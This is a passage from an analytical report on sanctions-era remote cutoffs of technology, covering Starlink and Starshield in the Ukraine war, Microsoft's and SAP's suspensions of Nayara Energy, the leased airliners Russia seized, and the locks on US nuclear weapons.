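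The slowdown also began before February. According to the institute's figures in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026), Russia's monthly gains peaked at around 600 square kilometres in November 2025 and then declined for months. In April 2026 Russia lost a net 116 square kilometres, its first monthly loss since August 2024. Over the first four months of the year it advanced an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day, compared with 9.8 a year earlier, so winter weather alone does not explain the change. The institute's analysts listed the Starlink ban as one of several possible factors, along with Ukrainian counteroffensives and the Kremlin's own restrictions on messaging apps.

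Restrictions on Telegram make it harder to isolate the effect of losing Starlink. Russian units used the messaging app to send coordinates, share drone footage and coordinate air defence. Russia's internet censor slowed it down on 10 February, one day before the Ukrainian counterattacks that AFP measured. The authorities later agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, but it is unclear how much it had affected the troops by then. Some of them may have lost two of their main means of communication, Starlink and Telegram, for a few days.

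The cutoff's effect on long-range drones is the best established, because those drones depended directly on the satellite link and Russian commentators admitted the difficulty. The cutoff probably also disorganised some Russian units in February, when Ukraine was ready to attack. There is little basis for attributing any specific territorial gain to the cutoff.

### What Russian forces did next

Some tried to get back onto Starlink. Kolomychenko describes efforts to recruit Ukrainian citizens to activate terminals, and Telegram bots whose operators claimed they could activate them remotely. Registering through a front man was harder than before because he now had to be a Ukrainian with a tax number, whom the authorities could trace and prosecute. A captured terminal already on the list would presumably have worked until the unit that lost it reported it missing. Ruslan Leviev, founder of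 the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, thought soldiers might be able to change the terminals' serial numbers. That would help only if SpaceX relied on a number the holder could edit rather than a secret key stored inside the terminal. Nobody seems to have shown that any of these methods restored service for more than a few terminals.

Kolomychenko argues that the Russian army could do without Starlink because it still had its military radio networks and the fibre-optic cables it had laid behind the front. She expected slower communications, worse coordination of mobile groups and trouble transmitting drone video, which would mean "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems". The Ukrainian military analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko told Euromaidan Press that Russia could not fully replace Starlink because it had no equivalent.

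Kolomychenko and Kovalenko disagree less than they seem to. Kolomychenko was right about command, which did not collapse. A headquarters can send its orders by cable or radio. Kovalenko was right about the drones, at least for the first few months, since neither cable nor radio will carry live video from a cheap drone 100 km away. Russia's existing satellite systems would not do it either. One of them, Gonets, is so slow that it can carry only short text messages.

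Russian forces already had a partial substitute for their drones' satellite links. In a mesh network, each drone in a group passes the signal on to the next, so an operator can control one that is far out of direct range. According to Beskrestnov, drones linked in this way struck a bus carrying miners on 1 February, the day SpaceX imposed its restrictions, and killed at least 12 people. The method requires many drones in the air at once, all with the right modem, which some Russian types lack. This makes it an expensive replacement for a terminal that a unit could order online.

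The larger project was Rassvet, a Russian constellation of satellites in low orbit. A Ukrainian drone commander estimated in February that Russia would need about six months to find an alternative to Starlink. The first batch of Rassvet satellites went up in March. Supercluster's *What We Know About Russia's Answer to Starlink* reports that they stayed at around 500 km instead of reaching their operating altitude of 800 km, and that one had already fallen out of orbit. Another batch followed in July. Nikolaev (2026), in the Russian state television report *На Украине заявили, что Россия использует спутники "Рассвет" в военных целях*, cites a Ukrainian intelligence count of 32 satellites in the two batches. Starlink has thousands. So few satellites in low orbit are bound to leave gaps in coverage, and an operator would have to time a flight around them.

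In September, after the six months had passed, Gutterman still thought that the troubled satellites and a shortage of ground terminals could keep Russia waiting for years (*Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*). A month later, Kirichenko (2026) reported in *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* that the network was small and partly broken but already steering drones over the front. In November, Ukrainian intelligence said Russia was using it for military communications, according to Flynn (2026) in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*.

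Physical evidence came in early December. Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* describes satellite equipment that Ukrainian specialists found inside a Molniya, the same type of drone that had carried Starlink terminals a year earlier, but notes that the scale of use remains unclear. It also raises the possibility, without proof, that Russia has added the 36 satellites it effectively seized from the British company OneWeb in 2022. Vivdych's (2026) *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit* reports that Russia launched a third batch of its own satellites that week.

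By late 2026, Russian forces had regained some ability to control drones by satellite, ten months after they lost it. Nobody has published a figure for how much. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have a reason to emphasise what Rassvet can do because they want allies to take it seriously. Russian state television, which has its own reason to promote the system, told viewers it was in many ways better than Starlink. A reasonable guess is that Russia has recovered a small but growing part of what it had in January.

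### Cutoffs that hurt a partner

SpaceX's control over Starlink helped Ukraine in February 2026 but reportedly harmed it in 2022. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had ordered the company to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian offensive to retake the Kherson region. According to the agency's sources, at least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official blamed the outage for the failure of an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav. Musk reportedly feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine retook the area within weeks, so the cutoff, if it happened, probably only delayed the advance.

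Such an order would not have required a list of terminals, because SpaceX could easily stop service across a whole area, cutting off everyone there.

In March 2025, days after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky in the White House, the American company Maxar confirmed that the US government had temporarily suspended Ukrainian accounts in a government programme that gave partners access to its satellite images. Washington was also withholding military aid and intelligence at the time. On 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia, it agreed to resume both. The users were easy to identify because each had a named account. Losing access to the images also took longer to affect Ukraine than losing a connection would have, because Ukraine kept the images it had already downloaded, and these went out of date over days or weeks as Russian troops moved.

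One night in mid-October 2026, Ukrainian drones that had come to depend on Starshield, a military version of Starlink, began losing their connections when they flew fast. It was unclear who had decided to restrict the service. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reports that some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time while flying at 110 to 120 km/h, although the new formal limit was 160. Slowing down restored the link but made the drones easier to shoot down. Some strike drones need a high speed just to take off, and at least one unit cancelled missions. In February SpaceX had used a lower limit, 90 km/h, against Russian drones on Starlink.

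Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits on speed were up to the military and ultimately the president. Administration officials told Axios that the government did not control SpaceX and had ordered nothing. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, cited sources who contradicted the officials. Arhirova (2026), in *'It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon'*, reported that Trump said he was not responsible and did not think Musk was, while his vice president hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. A senior European official told Arhirova that Ukraine had received no clear explanation of who had ordered the limits or why.

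Musk promised in March 2025 never to disconnect Ukraine from Starlink. He could argue that he kept the promise, since Starshield is a separate service and nobody disconnected it entirely. But the promise did little for a crew whose drone needed to fly at 150 km/h. A company's assurance covers only the company's own decisions, and users may not find out who else can change the service until it changes.

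On 24 October, after more than a week, Ukraine's defence minister said that connections were stable at over 400 km/h. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) reports that he credited direct dialogue and Zelensky's diplomacy with Washington. Ukraine could get its service back by asking because the people able to restore it were still willing to talk. Russia had nobody to ask, and its engineers were still launching satellites in December.

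## Software licences and cloud accounts withdrawn

Ukraine recovered its Starshield connections through diplomacy, but a company that loses software or a cloud account can also sue. An Indian oil refiner sued Microsoft in July 2025, and the suit appears to have worked, since Microsoft restored its accounts two days after the court first heard the case. The refiner then needed fourteen months to win an interim order against the German company SAP. Both cases involved the same sanctions and the same court, but they differed in how firmly the sanctions bound the vendor and in what the vendor had withdrawn.

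### Nayara Energy loses its email

Nayara Energy runs some 7,000 petrol stations and a refinery at Vadinar, on India's west coast, that has about 8% of the country's refining capacity. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara, citing Rosneft's stake and the Russian crude that the refinery processes. S&P Global (2025) reports that 72% of the crude delivered to Vadinar that year was Russian, and that the Indian government says it does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions.

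Within days Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook email and Teams messaging, and the company lost access to its data on Microsoft's cloud, although it said it had paid for its licences in full. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), which carries a report by the Indian news agency PTI, dates the suspension to Monday 28 July. But Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* cites Reuters' sources, who said it began the previous Tuesday. The earlier date is more plausible, because by the 28th Nayara had petitioned a court and was already using another email provider.

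The substitute provider, Rediff.com of Mumbai, let Nayara's staff write to each other again but could not retrieve their old messages, which remained in Microsoft's cloud.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under the section of India's arbitration law that allows temporary protection, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court, Microsoft and Nayara*. The first order in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025) is dated 28 July. Nobody appeared for Microsoft, and the judge did not order it to restore anything. He gave Nayara until the next day to deliver notice of the case and set a hearing for 30 July. Microsoft restored the accounts at 10 a.m. that day, before the hearing began.

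No judge decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut Nayara off. The Delhi High Court noted that the services were back, closed the case, let Nayara file again if necessary, and left all the parties' rights and contentions open. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) made much the same claim in its headline. A week later, Nayara had to go back for a written order that it could send Microsoft its grievances and that Microsoft would address them.

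Microsoft said only that it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The argument that the court influenced Microsoft therefore rests on timing. The timing is suggestive, but the EU discussions, or a second look at the sanctions by Microsoft's lawyers, could have produced the same result in the same week.

Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* attributes the refinery's output cuts at the time of the suspension to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts with Nayara after the sanctions. Nobody seems to have blamed any lost production on the missing email.

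### Why a court in Delhi could reach the vendor

An Indian court has no direct access to Microsoft's servers, but it can give orders to Microsoft Corporation (India), the subsidiary that supplied Nayara. That subsidiary has staff, property and many other customers in the country. A vendor that wants to keep selling there can't easily ignore an injunction, wherever its servers are.

Nayara also argued that no American or Indian law required Microsoft, an American company, to stop serving it. WorldECR remarks that technology companies often drop sanctioned customers out of caution, even where the law does not require it. If Microsoft acted out of caution, the lawsuit showed that withdrawing service also carried a legal risk.

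SAP had less room to give way. Nayara uses its software for accounts, purchasing, plant maintenance, payroll and tax, and has customised it over 18 years. Justice Amit Bansal (2025) recounts the dispute in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*. On 24 July 2025, SAP's Indian subsidiary emailed Nayara that its licence had become inactive because of an "export issue" and that it could no longer provide support. Nayara protested at the end of August. SAP replied on 2 September that it had to suspend all transactions because it was headquartered in the EU.

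Nayara's lawyers said the contract was between two Indian companies, under Indian law, for services in India. SAP's lawyers answered that the EU regulation requires European companies to use their best efforts to keep foreign subsidiaries from undermining sanctions, and that the contract made support subject to EU and German export law. They also said the support came from Germany. According to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*, SAP's lawyers told the judge that SAP officials would end up in a German jail if they complied.

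Bansal refused an urgent order on 23 September. He thought SAP had made some valid points and that matters were partly out of the Indian subsidiary's control.

On 21 September 2026 another judge of the same court, Vikas Mahajan, reached the opposite decision and ordered SAP India to restore all support at once to what it had been before 24 July 2025. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports his reasoning that the contract gave Indian law priority over conflicting foreign rules, that the Indian subsidiary would suffer no inconvenience, and that SAP could not rely on "unproven EU sanctions" at that stage of the case. He also mentioned the oil crisis caused by the war with Iran, which made a large refinery's software a matter of public interest.

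The headline of Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts* is broader than the ruling, which is interim; the court found only a prima facie breach. The order binds the Indian subsidiary, but SAP's lawyers had said that the support came from Germany. If the German parent will not release the updates and licence keys, SAP India may be in breach of an order it cannot carry out. It is unclear whether SAP has restored the service.

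### What stops at once and what decays

The two cutoffs affecting Nayara involved different kinds of software. Microsoft ran the email and stored the messages, while Nayara ran the SAP system itself and seems to have kept running it throughout. Its petition complained that it was no longer receiving corrections, security patches, expert help, the keys to install the software on new hardware, or the separate keys to modify it, but did not complain that the software had stopped.

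A third kind of program, between these two, runs on the customer's computer but checks from time to time whether the subscription is still valid, which makes it a form of expiring licence.

| | On the vendor's servers | Installed, with a subscription check | Installed, with a permanent licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Service stops and the files are out of reach | Works | Works |
| Following months | Holder changes provider, and loses old data unless it kept copies | Stops when the check fails | Unrepaired faults pile up; new laws and new hardware cause trouble |
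| What the holder needs | Another provider and its own backups | Unlocking, or different software | Engineers who know the system |

Software cut off from updates can decay slowly or suddenly, depending on what changes around it. India revised its goods and services tax on 22 September 2025. The next day, Nayara's lawyer told the court that the company could not issue invoices because it needed an update that SAP had blocked. SAP's lawyer replied that SAP had not released an update for the new tax to anyone. Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*, a PTI report from March 2026, lists higher risks of software failure and inconsistent data among Nayara's complaints, but gives no example of a failure. Nayara obviously found a way to keep selling fuel, though it may have been laborious.

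Installed software can stay in use for years after its vendor leaves, as it has in Russia. SAP sided with the sanctions in early 2022, left the country and ended support there. CNews' *Лицом к Западу. «Роснефть» срочно понадобились специалисты по SAP* (2026) reports that Rosneft, Nayara's largest shareholder along with an investment consortium, was advertising for SAP specialists in the summer of 2026. The Russian technology site complained that Rosneft seemed in no hurry to switch to a Russian product. Despite its large budget and strong political reasons to drop German software, Rosneft had apparently decided that maintaining the software itself was cheaper than replacing it.

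Holders can even move such a system. According to CNews' *Novardis и Itglobal.com реализовали миграцию SAP-системы международной компании в частное облако* (2026), two contractors moved an international company's SAP system to a private cloud in Russia. This is weaker evidence of independence, because an international company might still obtain its licence keys lawfully in another country.

### Western software in Russia

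The withdrawal from Russia was the largest of its kind. Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, Adobe and many others stopped new sales there in March 2022. Existing customers mostly kept what they had installed, while support and cloud services ended at different times. Microsoft kept some cloud products available to Russian companies until March 2024, when it moved to block them after the EU had banned the supply of business-management and design software to Russian companies.

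Citrix, an American company whose software lets employees use office programs remotely, stopped providing technical support to the oil pipeline operator Transneft on 14 March 2022 and blocked its customer account. Transneft had paid for support until 30 June and could claim only money for the three and a half months it lost.

A Russian government plan from March 2022 also proposed to reduce the effect of losing a licence by lifting liability for using unlicensed software whose owners came from countries that had joined the sanctions. That proposal does not appear to have become a general law. The government did legalise importing branded goods without the brand owner's consent, and it later banned state customers from using foreign software in important parts of critical infrastructure from 2025. Tolerating unlicensed copies conflicts with demanding Russian replacements, since a free copy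 of the familiar product makes the replacement harder to sell.

Permission to copy would have helped only with installed software. A Russian firm can run an unlicensed copy of a design program for years if someone has removed the licence check, but it cannot copy an email service, because the service runs on the vendor's servers. An unlicensed copy also becomes outdated like any other unsupported software, and whoever removed the check may have added harmful code.

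### When the vendor's own government gives the order

American sanctions bind Microsoft fully, while European sanctions applied only to peripheral parts of its business, if at all. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and the US government named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, as a target. The Associated Press reported in May, citing staff at the court, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

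Microsoft disputed how others described the incident. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had not stopped or suspended services to the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, since the official lost his account while the court kept its other services. Microsoft's wording does not make clear whether the company or the court's own administrators, under pressure, switched off the account.

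Like Nayara, Khan soon had a substitute. The court does not seem to have sued Microsoft in the Netherlands. A Dutch judge could have given orders to Microsoft's Dutch subsidiary, much as the Delhi judge could to the Indian one, but the parent would then have had to choose between obeying a Dutch court and obeying the US Treasury. SAP said it faced the same kind of choice between Delhi and Germany.

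On 7 October 2019 Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, announced that it would deactivate all accounts in Venezuela because of an executive order that President Trump had signed in August. Customers had until 28 October to download their files. Adobe at first refused refunds, then promised them. The order was aimed at the Venezuelan government and its supporters, not at freelance designers, so Adobe was probably reading it cautiously.

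On the day the deadline expired, Adobe announced that the US government had granted it a licence to continue, and offered customers 90 days free. Users' access depended on that licence, which three weeks of bad publicity may have helped to secure, and not on unlocking the software or winning a case.

Adobe's programs run on the customer's own computer and can work offline for weeks, but then they need confirmation that the subscription is valid. In Adobe's case, an installed copy of Photoshop would therefore also have stopped working, though later than the online storage.

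### The law on switching off a customer

The American rules that let a lender disable equipment after a default would not have justified the cutoffs at Nayara, which had not defaulted. Software vendors are also rarely lenders. They usually keep the copyright and sell permission to use a copy, so the terms of that permission matter most.

In an early American case, the cosmetics company Revlon withheld payment in 1990 for inventory software it considered faulty. The supplier, Logisticon, disabled the software over a telephone line one night, and work at two distribution centres stopped for about three days. Revlon sued, but the companies settled without a ruling.

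In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.* (1991), a federal court in Minnesota sided with a vendor that had remotely shut off a farm-equipment dealer's software, because the dealer had stopped paying and the contract allowed the shutdown. In 1996 a court in California let a customer pursue a computer-crime claim against a supplier accused of hiding a time limit in an update. A vendor seems to have a strong legal position if its contract allows a shutdown and the customer owes money, and a weak one if it hid the mechanism.

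The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model state law on software licences, first permitted remote disablement under strict conditions, then banned it in 2002. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted the model law.

Sanctions raise a different issue, because the vendor claims that another country's law forbids it to perform, not that the customer breached the contract. Indian courts have been sceptical of this defence. *Sanctions 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers (Mehrotra, Agrawal and Goel, 2026), describes a 2016 decision in which the Calcutta High Court refused to excuse a trading company from delivering Iranian sulphur, because the US sanctions applied only to Americans and mere difficulty was no defence. In 2026 an Indian company-law tribunal rejected similar arguments from the Indian affiliates of American chemical companies, which had withheld payment from a trader on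 an American sanctions list, in a case where the contracts, goods and currency were all Indian.

The Gauhati High Court made an exception in June 2026, when it accepted a bank's refusal to process payments connected with ships belonging to a sanctioned Iranian company. Mehrotra and colleagues give two reasons: the contract documents required compliance with sanctions, and the customer had made incorrect disclosures that broke Indian law. Much therefore depends on how the contract is drafted. SAP's contract with Nayara had clauses supporting each side. One freed SAP from liability if export law, expressly including that of the EU and Germany, forced it to suspend support. Another gave Indian law priority. Bansal found the first persuasive enough to make Nayara wait, and Mahajan relied on the second. After the two rulings, vendors will presumably lengthen the first clause and remove the second,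 at least where the customer lacks the bargaining power to object.

A favourable court must also have assets it can seize or someone it can order to comply. Transneft filed seven suits in Russia in September 2024 against IBM, Cisco, Citrix and Red Hat, and courts granted all of them. It then appealed against one of the judgments it had won. *Суд отменил взыскание с Citrix 4,7 миллиона рублей убытков "Транснефти"* (2026), from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that the lower courts had awarded 4.7 million roubles against Citrix but nothing against the British company that had signed the licence agreement or the Moscow reseller that had supplied the support certificates. In October 2026 a higher court sent the case back for rehearing, as Transneft had wanted.

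The likely reason for the appeal is that Citrix has few assets in Russia to collect from. ПРАЙМ's *Суд подтвердил взыскание 17 миллионов рублей с Citrix и Cloud* (2026) reports that, in a parallel case, an appeal court in November upheld an award of 17 million roubles (roughly $200,000) against all three companies jointly. Only the reseller had appealed. It will probably pay for a cutoff it did not order, and Transneft's support will still not resume.

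A judgment won at home cannot reliably be enforced abroad either. The Russian fertiliser maker EuroChem won a $2 billion judgment in Moscow against Tecnimont, an engineering group whose plant contracts had ended after EU sanctions. EuroChem tried to enforce it in India, but the Bombay High Court dismissed its appeal, according to Joshi's *Bombay High Court dismisses EuroChem appeal in ₹19,500-crore Tecnimont dispute*.

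Suing in a local court helps a holder most while the controller still does business in that country and hopes to continue, as Microsoft did in India. Western firms that had already left Russia had given up on that market, so Russian courts had no leverage over them.

### What buyers did next

European governments drew lessons mainly from the case of the email account in The Hague. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state-owned company. That month, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's system. Austria's armed forces switched about 16,000 workstations to the free LibreOffice programs, saying they wanted independence rather than savings.

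Open-source software has no licence that a foreign company can withdraw, and the holder can pay anyone to maintain it. But switching to it is slow and unpopular with staff, and replacing software like Nayara's SAP system is much harder than replacing a word processor.

Other buyers keep the American supplier but ask for a system that can run without it. NATO's communications agency signed a contract with Google in November 2025 for a cloud that runs on isolated hardware. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026 and says it can run indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. In February Microsoft extended its range so that customers could run its office servers and large AI models on a closed network with no link to its cloud.

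A disconnected system removes the two quickest forms of control, since no shutdown command can arrive and the data sits in the holder's building. The software still needs patches, however, so the supplier can exert slower control by withholding them. A buyer who received none would be in the position Nayara was in with SAP, with a working system that fewer outsiders each year know how to repair. The contract may also contain a licence that expires. A buyer should find out what happens the day after a renewal fails to arrive, because a brochure for a "disconnected" system may not cover it.

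Third-party maintenance would ease the slow decay of software that has lost its vendor's support. In July 2026 the European Commission made legally binding SAP's commitments on support for software that customers run on their own machines. ServerNews' *Еврокомиссия одобрила обязательства SAP по устранению нарушений антиконкурентного законодательства* (2026) notes that critics had accused SAP of depriving such customers of support to push them into its cloud, and of restricting outside firms. The Commission's concern was competition, but a customer who can hire another firm for support is also harder for a vendor to cut off.

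Vendors have also made promises to reassure buyers. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would contest any order to suspend cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary, and would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also planned to store copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep the services running if it lost.

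Microsoft's promise to contest suspension orders in court has some value, because a lawsuit buys time and a government may hesitate to start a case it could lose. But the promise covers only orders to suspend operations, and Khan lost his account through sanctions on one person, which are ordinary law and leave little to contest. It also covers only European public bodies, so a private company in Nayara's position would not benefit. If Microsoft lost in court, it would have to obey, and continued service would depend on whether its partners could run the system from the copies in Switzerland, which nobody has tried.

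EU sanctions set off both of Nayara's cutoffs, although European buyers worry about Washington. An Indian buyer has reason to be wary of both European and American suppliers, much as Chinese officials are wary of American chips. When Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models under the American export directive, a buyer with one of them installed on its own machines would at least have had time to look for a replacement.

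## Seized aircraft and nuclear weapons on foreign soil

SAP could not stop the software it had sold to Nayara, but it could withhold updates and keys. The foreign companies that owned much of Russia's airline fleet had even less control over their aircraft in 2022. None could lock its planes from abroad, and within two weeks of invading Ukraine, Russia had banned the planes from leaving. The United States kept much more control over the nuclear weapons it stationed in allied countries, fitting them with some of the strongest locks any state has built and posting guards beside them. Ukraine inherited warheads whose launch codes stayed in Moscow, and bargained over them for more than two years.

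### Airliners that nobody could lock

An airline holds the planes it leases, but the lessor owns them. When the war began on 24 February 2022, Russian airlines had 515 planes on lease from foreign companies, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). EU rules banned the supply of aircraft to Russia from 26 February and gave companies until 28 March to wind down existing leases, so the lessors wanted their planes back at once.

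*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), the High Court judgment that later decided which insurers would pay, recounts the following weeks day by day. On 26 February, AerCap, a large Irish lessor, asked its Russian customers to fly their planes to France, Spain or Ireland. It then sent notices of default and termination, which ended the leases on paper but had no physical effect on planes still in Russia.

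Where a plane happened to be mattered more. On 2 March AerCap kept one from leaving Turkey but failed to ground another in the Dominican Republic. The next day it failed there again with a plane leased to the charter airline Azur, and the plane flew home to Russia. Four days later it flew to Egypt, and AerCap eventually recovered it. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE), another lessor, recovered a plane that had landed in Mexico City on 8 March. Another of DAE's planes flew to Hong Kong the same day and was back in Russia by 10 March.

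The Russian aviation authority saw the danger and on 5 March advised airlines with foreign-registered leased planes to stop flying abroad. The export ban took effect on 10 March. Vitaly Savelyev, the transport minister, said 78 planes had been lost abroad, and a year later gave the number as 75. S7, a large private airline, later took eight months to return two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that it was not allowed to fly in Russia anyway. One of its shareholders told the Russian edition of Forbes that the government, not the airline, decided which planes left.

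The planes also needed airworthiness certificates from the countries where they were registered. On 12 March Bermuda, where many of the leased planes were registered, suspended its certificates for aircraft operating in Russia. Two days later President Putin signed a law that let Russia register the planes and issue its own certificates. The new procedure did not require the lessor's consent or proof that the plane had left its old register. By 22 March, Savelyev said, Russia had transferred almost 800 aircraft to its own register, a number that probably includes Russian-owned planes that had been on foreign registers.

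Bermuda's suspension was a kind of remote control, but it worked only on people who recognised Bermuda's authority. It had little practical effect within Russia after a few days. It still mattered abroad, because a country that respected the lessor's claim might seize the plane. Savelyev told a parliamentary committee that the planes would never leave Russia except to fly to friendly countries.

### How the fleet kept flying

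Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support in early March 2022, and the EU banned maintenance as well as parts. Aircraft need constant maintenance, and even Putin seemed unsure how long these would last. In September 2022 he wondered aloud whether Russia would fly them for one more year, two or three.

Russian airlines have flown the seized aircraft for more than four years. Even with some airports closed by the war, they carried 95 million passengers in 2022, compared with 111 million the year before. The government spent 174 billion roubles (very roughly $2.5 billion) supporting aviation that year. It paid by the distance passengers flew, so an airline that parked its planes got nothing. Airlines took parts from idle aircraft and bought others through intermediaries. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines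 between May 2022 and June 2023. Aeroflot, the state carrier, sent an Airbus to Iran for maintenance.

In June 2025 the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) wrote that most of the aircraft in the English litigation were still in Russia and still carrying passengers. In November 2026 the transport ministry proposed extending the special rules for leased planes to the end of 2028, Meduza reports. In its June 2022 plan, the government expected at least 70% of the foreign fleet to remain in operation until the end of 2025. The cutoff has not grounded the fleet, but independent figures on how many planes are airworthy by Western standards are hard to find, so the cutoff may have reduced safety more than is apparent from the passenger numbers.

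### Who paid for the aircraft

By 2025 Russian airlines had paid to settle foreign lessors' claims on 204 of the 407 planes that remained after others had been seized abroad, returned or bought. AerCap received about $1.3 billion in six settlements between August and December 2023, and DAE received $119 million for planes leased to Aeroflot. Sources cited in the Russian press had predicted in 2022 that sanctions would make such deals rare.

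A holder with the planes, the mechanics and its government's protection had no immediate need to pay. But the Russian state had set aside some 300 billion roubles to buy the planes, and its ministers repeatedly denied expropriating anything. Settling a plane's ownership also reduces the risk of its arrest abroad. The lessors' remaining leverage probably came from countries that still recognised their ownership.

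The lessors claimed the rest of their losses from their insurers. Each policy had two parts, one for war risks, such as confiscation by a government, and one for all other risks. The all-risks insurers would have to pay if the airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons, and the war-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian government was responsible. Which part applied also mattered to AerCap, because its war cover was limited to $1.2 billion.

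In June 2025, after a five-month trial, Butcher ruled that the lessors had lost their aircraft on 10 March 2022 because of the export ban, so the war-risks insurers had to pay. The Judiciary of England and Wales' summary of *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) gives the insured value of the 147 aircraft and associated engines as more than $4.5 billion. Several lessors had already settled with some of their insurers, and Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute* puts the claims still at trial at more than $3 billion. A legal briefing on Legal 500 calls the £809 million award the largest ever made by a UK court. Oddy's *Russian aircraft policy claims* reports that in September 2025 the judge refused the insurers permission to appeal and ordered them to pay about $240 million in interest.

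The insurers then tried to pass the loss on. A court rejected an attempt by two of them to recover about $340 million, leaving them to pursue whatever rights they had taken over from the lessors (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). A separate trial concerns the insurance that the Russian airlines themselves had arranged, and the reinsurers argue that Russian law bars lessors from claiming directly, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*. The litigation has compensated owners who had no other way of reaching their property, but it has not returned any planes.

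Russia also kept 36 satellites belonging to OneWeb, an internet company partly owned by the British government. They were at Baikonur, the Russian-run launch site in Kazakhstan, awaiting launch on 4 March 2022. The Russian space agency, Roscosmos, demanded a guarantee that nobody would use them for military purposes, then demanded that Britain sell its stake. It also refused to refund the launch, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Russian space agency refuses to launch OneWeb satellites*. *Russia seeks OneWeb swap for Soyuz parts* (Forrester, 2023) describes a later proposal to exchange the satellites for Russian rocket parts held in French Guiana. OneWeb built replacements and launched its final batch from India. Advanced Television's *OneWeb gives up on stolen satellites* (2023) reports that OneWeb's chief executive had largely given up on recovering the originals, worth about $50 million.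 Ukrainian reporting suggests, without proof, that Russia has since added them to its own network, which would mean it gained the use of the satellites as well as a bargaining chip.

### American nuclear weapons in allied countries

From the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles to deliver in a war. Americans officially kept custody of the weapons. In late 1960, however, a congressional subcommittee found fully operational nuclear weapons loaded on planes on runways in Germany and Turkey, with foreign pilots in the cockpits and a single American sentry with a carbine. The sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot for trying to take off without authority. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the subcommittee, told him to shoot the bomb instead. A congressional committee's study called the custody arrangements "fictional",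 according to a document held by the National Security Archive.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy recommended electronic locks, though it later warned against fitting them to every weapon before anyone had experience using them. President Kennedy stopped sending more weapons to NATO allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*. In June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American troops.

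A permissive action link is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon that interrupts the arming circuits until someone enters the right code. Neither the weapon nor an AI chip with an expiring licence needs to receive a signal to be disabled, but the chip works until its licence runs out, whereas the weapon stays locked until the moment of use.

Anyone without the code can try to guess it or bypass the switch. Later links accept codes of six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Bypassing the switch is harder to prevent than guessing, because the holder can take the weapon apart. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes how designers dealt with this in his account of the links on a Columbia University website. Early links sat in accessible wiring, so designers buried later ones deep inside the weapon. From 1961, engineers at Livermore, a weapons laboratory,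 stopped trying to build an indestructible lock and worked on making the weapon ruin itself if someone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this was feasible.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, describes two features that can disable a nuclear weapon. An active protection system detects attempts to reach critical components and damages or destroys those components without human intervention. A command disablement system lets a person deliberately damage or destroy them without an explosion. Not every weapon has these features.

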